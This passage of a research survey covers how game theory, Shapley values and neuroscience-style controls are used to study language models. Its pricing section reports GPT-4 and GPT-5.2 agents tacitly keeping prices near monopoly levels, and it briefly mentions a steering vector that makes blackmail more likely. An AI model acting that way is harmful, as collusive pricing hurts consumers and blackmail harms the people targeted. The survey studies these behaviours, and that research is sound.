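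| Chance of another round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 75% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 25% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini changed its play on the side of the threshold where theory predicts it should. In the shortest matches, it grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini had no copies left by the third phase. Each of these tournaments ran only once, so the exact population counts may be partly due to chance, but the gap in cooperation is too large to be explained that way.

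The models also wrote a reason for every move. In the shortest matches, nearly all of Gemini's sampled reasons mentioned how soon the game might end. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning affected the choices and that memorised knowledge would have been of limited use. I find the first claim plausible but unproven, since a model could choose a move first and then write a reason to fit it. The second claim is weaker, because a model could have memorised the standard textbook advice to defect when the game is nearly over.

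### How newer models play

Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The cooperation games lasted ten rounds, a number given in the prompts, and the options had neutral names such as J and F. The table shows three players that behaved very differently.

| Share of choices that were cooperative | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
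|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | at least 99% | 86.9% | under 2.7% |
| Round 10 | 56.9% | 0% | under 2.7% |
| After the partner cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the partner defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano is closest to the equilibrium, but it isn't necessarily the best player, because the equilibrium is the right benchmark only against a partner who also follows it. A tit-for-tat partner, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against this partner, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting in all ten rounds earns 14 points, cooperating in all ten earns 30, and cooperating until the last round earns 32.

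Equilibrium theory also can't explain why a model departs from equilibrium play. Claude might have cooperated in round 10 because it values cooperation for its own sake, or because it didn't apply the game's logic to that decision. Affonso prefers the first explanation, because Claude's written reasoning mentions fairness, but accepts that the experiment can't exclude the second. One could ask the model, before it chooses, which option earns more in the last round. If it answered correctly and still cooperated, ignorance of the payoffs would not be the reason.

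Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures are hard to compare, because nine of the stronger models played only fixed strategies, while the other 16 also played one another. At the rates in the table, Claude would cooperate about 71 percent of the time if its partners had cooperated in three quarters of the previous rounds, but only 27 percent if they had cooperated in one quarter. Different opponents might therefore explain part of the 30-point gap that Affonso found between Anthropic's small and large models. They can't explain the behaviour of GPT-5 Nano, which defected whatever its partner did.

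GPT-5 Nano also seems unusual. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

Even the benchmark can be wrong if researchers misjudge what the players know. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models cooperated about 90 percent of the time through round 15. This would violate the equilibrium if they had known the game could not go past that round. The paper's first version described the limit as known, but the revised version says nobody had told the models about it, so their cooperation may have been consistent with equilibrium.

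### Recognising the game

As with published psychology tests, a model may recall the usual answer to the prisoner's dilemma instead of working from the payoffs. Researchers can check for this by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as multiplying every payoff by ten, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Yet *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that GPT-4o played more selfishly when the payoffs were smaller, and that switching from English to Vietnamese often reversed how models behaved.

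The names of the options can matter even more. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had open models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves. Three models with 32 to 72 billion weights cooperated in every round when asked for an immediate answer, even though the prompt said that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Removing the game's name or rescaling the payoffs didn't change this, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels did. A researcher who used only the original words might have concluded that these models were generous.

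They also examined the internals of Llama-3-8B, a smaller model that mostly defected. Its middle layers favoured defection, its later layers shifted strongly towards cooperation, and the last layer partly reversed that shift. Adjusting the residual stream along a single direction moved the model's choice smoothly from one option to the other. This is causal evidence, which equilibrium theory lacks, but it comes from the one model that didn't show the behaviour they wanted to explain.

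They conclude that the word-triggered habit, not a lack of competence, keeps models from playing equilibrium strategies. But their own test on 48 random games with neutral wording suggests that a lack of competence also plays a part. The best model came close to an equilibrium in only 42 percent of the games, and Llama-3-70B in none.

*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the options blue and yellow and never mentions prisoners, but a capable model could still recognise the game from its payoffs. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, therefore also changed the payoffs so that the familiar answer was no longer the profitable one.

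One of these tests used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing if the offer is rejected, though people often reject low offers. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, and so should reject any offer below 40 and accept any above it. Bin Tareaf showed every model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points. Of the twelve open models, only one set its threshold for accepting correctly, and it was the only one trained to reason. Two moved theirs part of the way and two moved theirs in the wrong direction. All twelve ran on a single consumer graphics card, so the largest current models may well do better.

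### Agents that set prices

Two firms that sell similar products face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in charge of competing firms for 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it cooperate with its rival. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

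Each unit cost 1 to make. The equilibrium price for a single period was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92. The paper's demand formula gives the profits at these two prices.

| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 1.92 | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| Firm charges 1.47 | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

The agents settled on prices well above 1.47. They charged the most under a prompt that only repeated the importance of profit, and their profits came close to a monopolist's. Their prices still averaged about 1.69 under a prompt that mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. The average price stayed the same when the agents were told to prefer early profits to late ones, although this should weaken cooperation by making future punishment matter less.

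Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 1.79, so two years of progress had not removed the effect.

They also tested whether the agents' written plans affected their prices. Payne and Alloui-Cros had not run such a test on the reasons their players gave. The researchers returned to an early period of a finished run, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, whereas sentences about undercutting the rival lowered them by 0.038. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but this alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The effects are small compared with the gap between 1.47 and the prices the agents reached, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of that gap.

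Economists usually explain high prices by the threat of punishment, but the agents responded only mildly to each other's price cuts. Under the profit-focused prompt, when the rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by about 0.01 on average in the next period, and this cut would grow to only 0.02 if the rival kept its price low. By the demand formula, a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.82 and met this response would increase its profit from 34 to 37. Undercutting would therefore have been profitable, unless the agents responded more harshly to larger cuts than the average suggests. The agents may have kept prices high to avoid a punishment that would rarely have followed a price cut.

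"Collusion" here means only that prices end up above the competitive level without anyone planning it. Earlier pricing programs, which learned by trial and error, reached such prices in simulations too. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also cites evidence from real markets that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Most of the experiments have only two firms, and both theory and laboratory studies with people suggest that high prices are harder to sustain with more firms.

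### Sharing credit among components

Game theory can also treat the parts of a network as players who work together. Researchers usually test whether a component matters by removing it and measuring how much the network's score falls. This test can fail when components can substitute for one another. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed five attention heads from Llama-3-8B, singly and together, and saw only small changes in its choice. The five heads may contribute little, or other heads may have compensated for their removal.

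Suppose a network answers correctly if either component A or component B works. Removing only one of them has no effect, because the other still works. Someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network fails when both are removed.

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a group's earnings that avoids this problem. Start with nothing, add the players one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes. Since the result depends on the order, average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the score when only the components in S work, the Shapley value of component i is

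φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where S contains the components that come before i.

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four axioms. The credits add up to the score of the whole group minus the score with nobody present (efficiency). Players who make the same difference to every group get equal credit (symmetry), and a player who never makes a difference gets none (null player). If the score is a sum of two scores, such as marks on two tests, each player's credit is the sum of their credits for the two (additivity).

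### Estimating the values

The 144 attention heads and blocks of neurons in Pythia-1B can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different groups, far too many to test, so researchers estimate the values by sampling.

1. Put the components in a random order.

2. Remove them all and measure the network's score.

3. Restore them one at a time in that order, measure the score after each, and credit the change to the component just restored.

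4. Repeat with new random orders and average the credits.

One order takes 145 measurements in Pythia-1B, and each measurement may involve thousands of test questions. In the example with A and B, A's credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so 100 orders give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.005 takes 10,000 orders.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, reduced the computation needed by finding the components with the largest Shapley values without estimating all the others precisely. They applied their algorithm to Inception-v3, an image classifier whose filters each respond to a particular pattern anywhere in the image. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the network's accuracy. They also identified filters responsible for biased predictions in face recognition, and suggested removing them as a quick repair.

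In a language model, the players can be layers, attention heads or the words of the prompt. Suppose a model rates how positive a review is. It gives 0 to an empty review, −1 to "not", −2 to "bad" and +1 to "not bad". The word "not" contributes −1 if it comes first and +3 if it joins "bad", so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 1. "Bad" contributes −2 if it comes first and +2 if it joins "not", so its value is 0. The credits add up to 1, the score of "not bad", but a reader who saw only the credits would think "bad" made no difference.

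### What the credits leave out

Shapley values divide credit fairly among components, but they don't show how the components work together. Suppose a network scores 1 with both A and B, and 0 with neither. If A and B are substitutes, either one alone also scores 1, so whichever is added first gets all the credit. If the network needs both, either one alone scores 0, so whichever is added second gets all the credit. Averaged over the two orders, each component gets 0.5 in both cases. But an engineer who wanted to switch off the behaviour would have to remove both components if they are substitutes, and only one if the network needs both. Removing the components singly and together distinguishes the two cases.

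The values also depend on what "removing" a component means. Researchers may set its activation to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on a different text. If a component outputs 10 on every text and the next step adds this to the score, replacing the output with zero gives the component a credit of 10, while replacing it with its average gives a credit of zero. Both credits are valid, but the first measures the component's total contribution and the second measures how much its response to this text matters. Like strong steering, setting an activation to zero can push it outside its normal range. Deleting words from a prompt has the same problem, since the remaining words may not form a sentence.

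Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their results cover any method that gives each input feature a share of the change in a model's output, provided the shares add up to the total change and a feature's share in the sum of two models is the sum of its shares in each. Shapley values meet both conditions. If the model can be complicated enough, using a feature's share to predict the effect of a small change in that feature may be no better than random guessing.

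Suppose two programs grade essays by length alone, and both give a four-page essay 8 points and an empty page 0. The first adds 2 points for every page. The second adds 6 points for each of the first two pages and subtracts 2 for each page after that. Length gets credit for all 8 points in both cases, but writing a little more would raise the grade under the first program and lower it under the second.

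The theorem limits what anyone can conclude from the credits alone. Just as a student could settle the question by submitting a slightly longer essay, a researcher can change an input or activation by a small amount and observe the output.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that crediting each feature separately can fail even for very simple functions, if several features interact. It proposes crediting groups of features instead. In the review, the phrase "not bad" would get a single credit of 1, which would not be divided between the two words.

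## Testing borrowed methods on systems whose workings are known

Researchers don't know in enough detail how a large language model works to check whether a Shapley value or a fitted utility describes it correctly. They can instead test the method on a system they already understand, much as a laboratory tries a new blood test on samples known to contain or lack the virus before using it on patients.

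Testing a method on networks that lack a mechanism matters as much as testing it on networks that have one. A method may report a mechanism in nearly every network, including those without one, and would seem excellent to someone who had tried it only on networks with a mechanism. Similarly, a model that merely follows the label can pass the original popcorn test.

### A chip as a laboratory animal

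In the best-known test of this kind, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the processor of an early Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed every connection between its roughly 3,500 transistors, accurately enough for a simulation to run real games. Jonas and Kording treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of an animal, and analysed the simulated chip as they would a brain.

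Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as registers that hold numbers and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The question was whether the methods would lead anyone towards this description.

Neuroscientists often learn what a brain area does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, then checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference. Disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, while 200 transistors each stopped two games and 186 each stopped exactly one.

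No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call any of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor may belong to an adder that Donkey Kong needs while starting up and Pitfall doesn't. The experiment correctly and repeatably identifies which transistors each game needs, but it doesn't show what any of them does. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would be more informative if the chip were repeating one known operation, such as an addition.

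Their other analyses also found real patterns.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is physically only one type |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "prefer" certain brightnesses | The ones examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Compare the activity of 64 transistors | Pairs look almost independent, but the whole group doesn't | The interactions are simple, though brain recordings look similar |
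| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms, with strength falling roughly as a power of frequency | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past | Some true influences | The analysis missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both signals are real but explain little of the computation |

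Neuroscientists often take a power law like the one in these rhythms as evidence that the brain is near a critical point. It would be hard to argue that a games processor is near one, so the rhythms are a warning for anyone who looks for critical points in language models.

One objection is that a chip is a poor model of a brain, and Jonas and Kording list many of the differences themselves. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and have far more inputs than a transistor, and healthy brain tissue can take over from damaged tissue. The brain evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Jonas and Kording reply that a small, noiseless chip with complete recordings ought to be easier to understand than a brain, so if a method fails on the chip, we need some other reason to trust it on a brain.

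That reply is convincing about size and noise, but less so about methods that rely on many units doing similar work, since those methods may suit a brain better than a chip. The simulation also covered only the start-up of each game, before any play, so the recordings missed much of what the chip can do.

Researchers can record and alter every part of a trained network, as with the chip, but nobody designed its internal mechanisms, as with a brain. They can also control the network's task much better than Jonas and Kording controlled the chip's, for example by giving it thousands of addition problems and nothing else. The methods' failures on the chip therefore don't necessarily carry over to networks, and researchers have to test the methods on networks directly.

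### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to depend on the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for their number. With 10,000 spots and the usual 5 percent threshold, about 500 would give false positives.

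For neural networks, the equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with randomised weights. They graded the resulting features with a common automatic procedure. A language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and describes what they have in common. A model then receives passages with some tokens marked, and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

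In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. One feature in an untrained 6.9-billion-weight model was active on the word "trainers", and another on "papers". These features are easy to describe because random layers don't erase the identity of a token. When Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the scores fell to about chance.

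The features did differ in a way the scores didn't measure. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The result counts against using a high average score as evidence of learned concepts, but it doesn't show that trained networks lack them.

Another control is to randomise parts of the tool while leaving the trained network unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of their autoencoders at or close to random values and trained the rest as usual. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge, compared with 0.72.

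The comparison is a little less damning than it looks, because one version left the features a good deal of room for learning. It allowed each feature's direction to move until its cosine similarity with its random start fell to 0.8. At that limit, a unit vector has a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to its start.

### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random-network control into a statistical test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculates

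p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test does not need many copies.

The paper applied this test to linear probes on BERT. Probes on every layer could tell positive from negative film reviews far more accurately than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

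The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the words and random layers pass it on. In Pythia-160M, a probe that predicted the coordinates of places from their names explained about 45 percent of the variation using only the model's embeddings, and about 38 percent after those embeddings had passed through random layers. The probe did better on the last trained layers than on the random ones, so training had added some information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

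The right control depends on the claim. Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters. Randomising all but the trained embeddings isolates what the other trained layers add, as Song and colleagues did in their untrained runs. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes on to propose that researchers treat every explanation as an estimate, like the result of a poll. They would first state which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. An explanation e then has an expected error

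L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D is zero when the two answers agree. The questions can include interventions, such as what the network would output if someone set a certain neuron to zero. Researchers would report the error of the best explanation, a margin of uncertainty and any rival explanations that fit equally well. The paper exempts exploratory work, which seems sensible, since a researcher looking for ideas can afford false alarms.

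### Several explanations for the same evidence

A method can pass the random-network test and still pick the wrong explanation, because several explanations may fit the evidence. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence allows only one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network whose two components, A and B, can substitute for each other, like those in the Shapley example. A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1.

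Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. Here A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same size. Forcing a component to 1 while the input is 0 shows which of the three circuits is correct.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
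|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A and B both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More data like that in the first two columns, even if more precise, would never distinguish the three explanations. A new intervention can only rule out some of the explanations that fit perfectly. In this network the interventions to try are obvious, but in a large one the backup routes may work only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance how to expose them. Until someone does, a researcher with only the first two columns would honestly report that either component is enough.

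### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a system with known features and test whether a method recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues defined 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, then made artificial activations by adding together about 20 features at a time. Some features were common and others rare, as in real models. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71 percent of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

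When every feature was equally common, the best design recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another found 3 of 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The artificial directions were unrelated to one another, though, and real features may be easier or harder to find if they are related.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) planted preferences in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to test whether models can describe them. They set up 100 characters, each with a choice to make, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height, and we ignore the other three attributes. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height is worth 54 − 32 = 22. A second flat that scores 0.5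 for light and 0.1 for height is worth 30 − 4 = 26, so Macbeth picks the second, which is darker and has a lower ceiling.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data. They then had the models make new choices and estimated the learned weights from those. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. This comparison is also a useful check on inferring preferences from choices, although the correlations could be below 1 because of imperfect learning, imperfect estimation or both.

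In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighted each attribute.

| Correlation of reported weights with estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Models with planted preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row rules out the explanation that the models relied on common-sense guesses, such as the guess most people would make that Macbeth likes high ceilings. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. Still, with a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights.

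Practice also improved reports about preferences that nobody had planted, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o, though some of the gain may come from learning how to use the scale. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may separately train it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly. Concept injection also gives the experimenter a known answer, but it tests a different ability because it plants a temporary state instead of a lasting preference.

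### Data with a known structure

Random directions only crudely imitate what a network learns from text, because concepts in text form hierarchies. PIRAMID, a group at the research organisation PrincInt, uses statistical physics to make more realistic test data. In *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (2026), Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson start from percolation, the study of clusters that form when someone fills in the squares of a grid at random. When few squares are filled, all the clusters are small. Above a critical share of filled squares, one cluster spans the grid. At exactly that share, there are clusters of every size, and their sizes follow a power law.

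In a space of many dimensions, these clusters branch like trees, without loops. To create a hierarchy, the method adds the links between neighbouring points in random order. Each link joins two smaller clusters into a larger one, and the method creates a hidden variable that every point in the larger cluster shares. A network then has to predict each point's target, which is the sum of the point's hidden variables divided by the square root of their number.

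Suppose a point has three variables: its own (−0.2), one it shares with its nearest neighbour (0.5), and one it shares with a larger cluster (1.0). Its target is their sum divided by √3, which is 1.3/√3, or about 0.75. The variables are like individual, breed and species, and the experimenter knows all their values.

Linear probes recovered the hidden variables more accurately from the trained network's activations than from the raw inputs. The advantage was smaller for variables shared by many points, probably because the layout of the inputs already reveals them. Accuracy hardly changed from layer to layer, so there was no sign that the network adds up the hierarchy step by step.

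Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson know what structure is in the data, but not what the network computes. Copying the target of the nearest known point predicted about as well as the network did, so a network may not need to represent the hierarchy to do the task. They acknowledge that interventions are needed, and they do not yet know whether sparse autoencoders go wrong on these data as they do on language models. PrincInt plans to turn the datasets into a public benchmark.

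In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a percolation task, generating 16-by-16 grids in which filled squares form an unbroken path from bottom to top. They calculated susceptibilities for the squares that had to be filled to complete a path, and predicted that models would learn the rule best from sparsely filled grids. They confirmed this by retraining, when models given more of the sparse grids learned to build tall clusters sooner and models given more of the crowded ones learned later.

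Testing the prediction by retraining gives stronger evidence than a plausible interpretation of the same numbers, because the prediction could have failed. This is true even though a person might have guessed the result, since a sparse grid has fewer alternative paths and each square on the path therefore matters more.

### From one model to another

A method that works on a small artificial system may fail on a commercial model, and a correct finding about one model may not hold for another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) argues that researchers need to state what they expect to carry over. For example, if one model has an attention head that attends to the previous token, another model might match it in any of five ways.

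| What carries over | Example |
|---|---|
| Function | The other model also has such a head |
| Position | The head is in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Development | It appears after a similar amount of training |
| Relations | It feeds the same kind of head in a later layer |
| Configuration | Its weights occupy a similar region of weight space |

Trott followed these heads through the training of Pythia models in four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine random starts for each size. In nearly every case, they appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them somewhat earlier and more strongly. Their positions varied much more, so finding one in layer 3 of one model doesn't mean another model will have one there.

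The 36 training runs are an easy case because they used the same data and closely related architectures. The measurements show which tokens the heads attend to, but not what the heads contribute to the output. A head that attends to the previous token is useful to almost any language model, so there is more reason to expect it in other models than to expect a "desperate" vector that makes blackmail more likely. Testing for such a vector would require repeating the steering experiment on models from other developers.

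### Tests for each method

The table shows which of the two kinds of test researchers have tried on the methods borrowed from physics, psychology and economics, and on the tools used with them. "Run" means that researchers have tried the test, whether or not the method passed. "Not checked" means that researchers may or may not have tried it.

| Method | Test with a known answer | Control with nothing to find |
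|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion for activations | Artificial paths that follow a chosen equation: not checked | Random layers: run, and the activations moved differently |
| Energy functions from weights | Artificial weights with a planted pattern: not checked | Shuffled or random weights: run, and most trained models differed |
| Phase transitions in generated text | Text from a source with a known transition: not checked | Artificial language with no apparent transition: run, and power laws still appeared |
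| Scaling exponents from text | Artificial text with chosen statistics: not checked | Text with its words shuffled: not checked |
| Local learning coefficient | Linear networks: run, and the estimates were accurate | Untrained networks: not checked |
| Susceptibilities | A known induction circuit: run, and the method found it | Untrained networks: not checked |
| Eigenvalues of weight matrices | Matrices with planted structure: not checked | Random matrices: theory gives the expected range |
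| Behavioural experiments | Models trained to follow a chosen rule: not checked | Programs that use only surface cues: not checked |
| Personality questionnaires | Characters with assigned traits: run, and large models' scores followed them | Programs that ignore the questions: not checked |
| Ability scores | Simulated test-takers with chosen abilities: not checked | Skills related only through computing power: not checked |
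| Linear probes | Hidden variables in percolation data: run, and probes recovered them | Random networks: run, and probes often succeeded there too |
| Steering | A planted direction with a chosen effect: not checked | Random directions: run, with no effect on Gemma's choices |
| Sparse autoencoders | Planted features: run, and most designs missed most features | Random networks and partly random autoencoders: run, and standard scores barely differed |
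| Self-reports | Planted preferences and injected concepts: run, with partial success | Models without the preferences and trials without injections: run, with few false reports |
| Preferences inferred from choices | Planted preference weights: run, and the estimates were close | Random choosers: run, and nearly all failed a demanding test |
| Game play | Programs with known strategies: not checked | Players that choose at random: not checked |
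| Shapley values | Small networks with known backup components: not checked | Networks with random weights: not checked |
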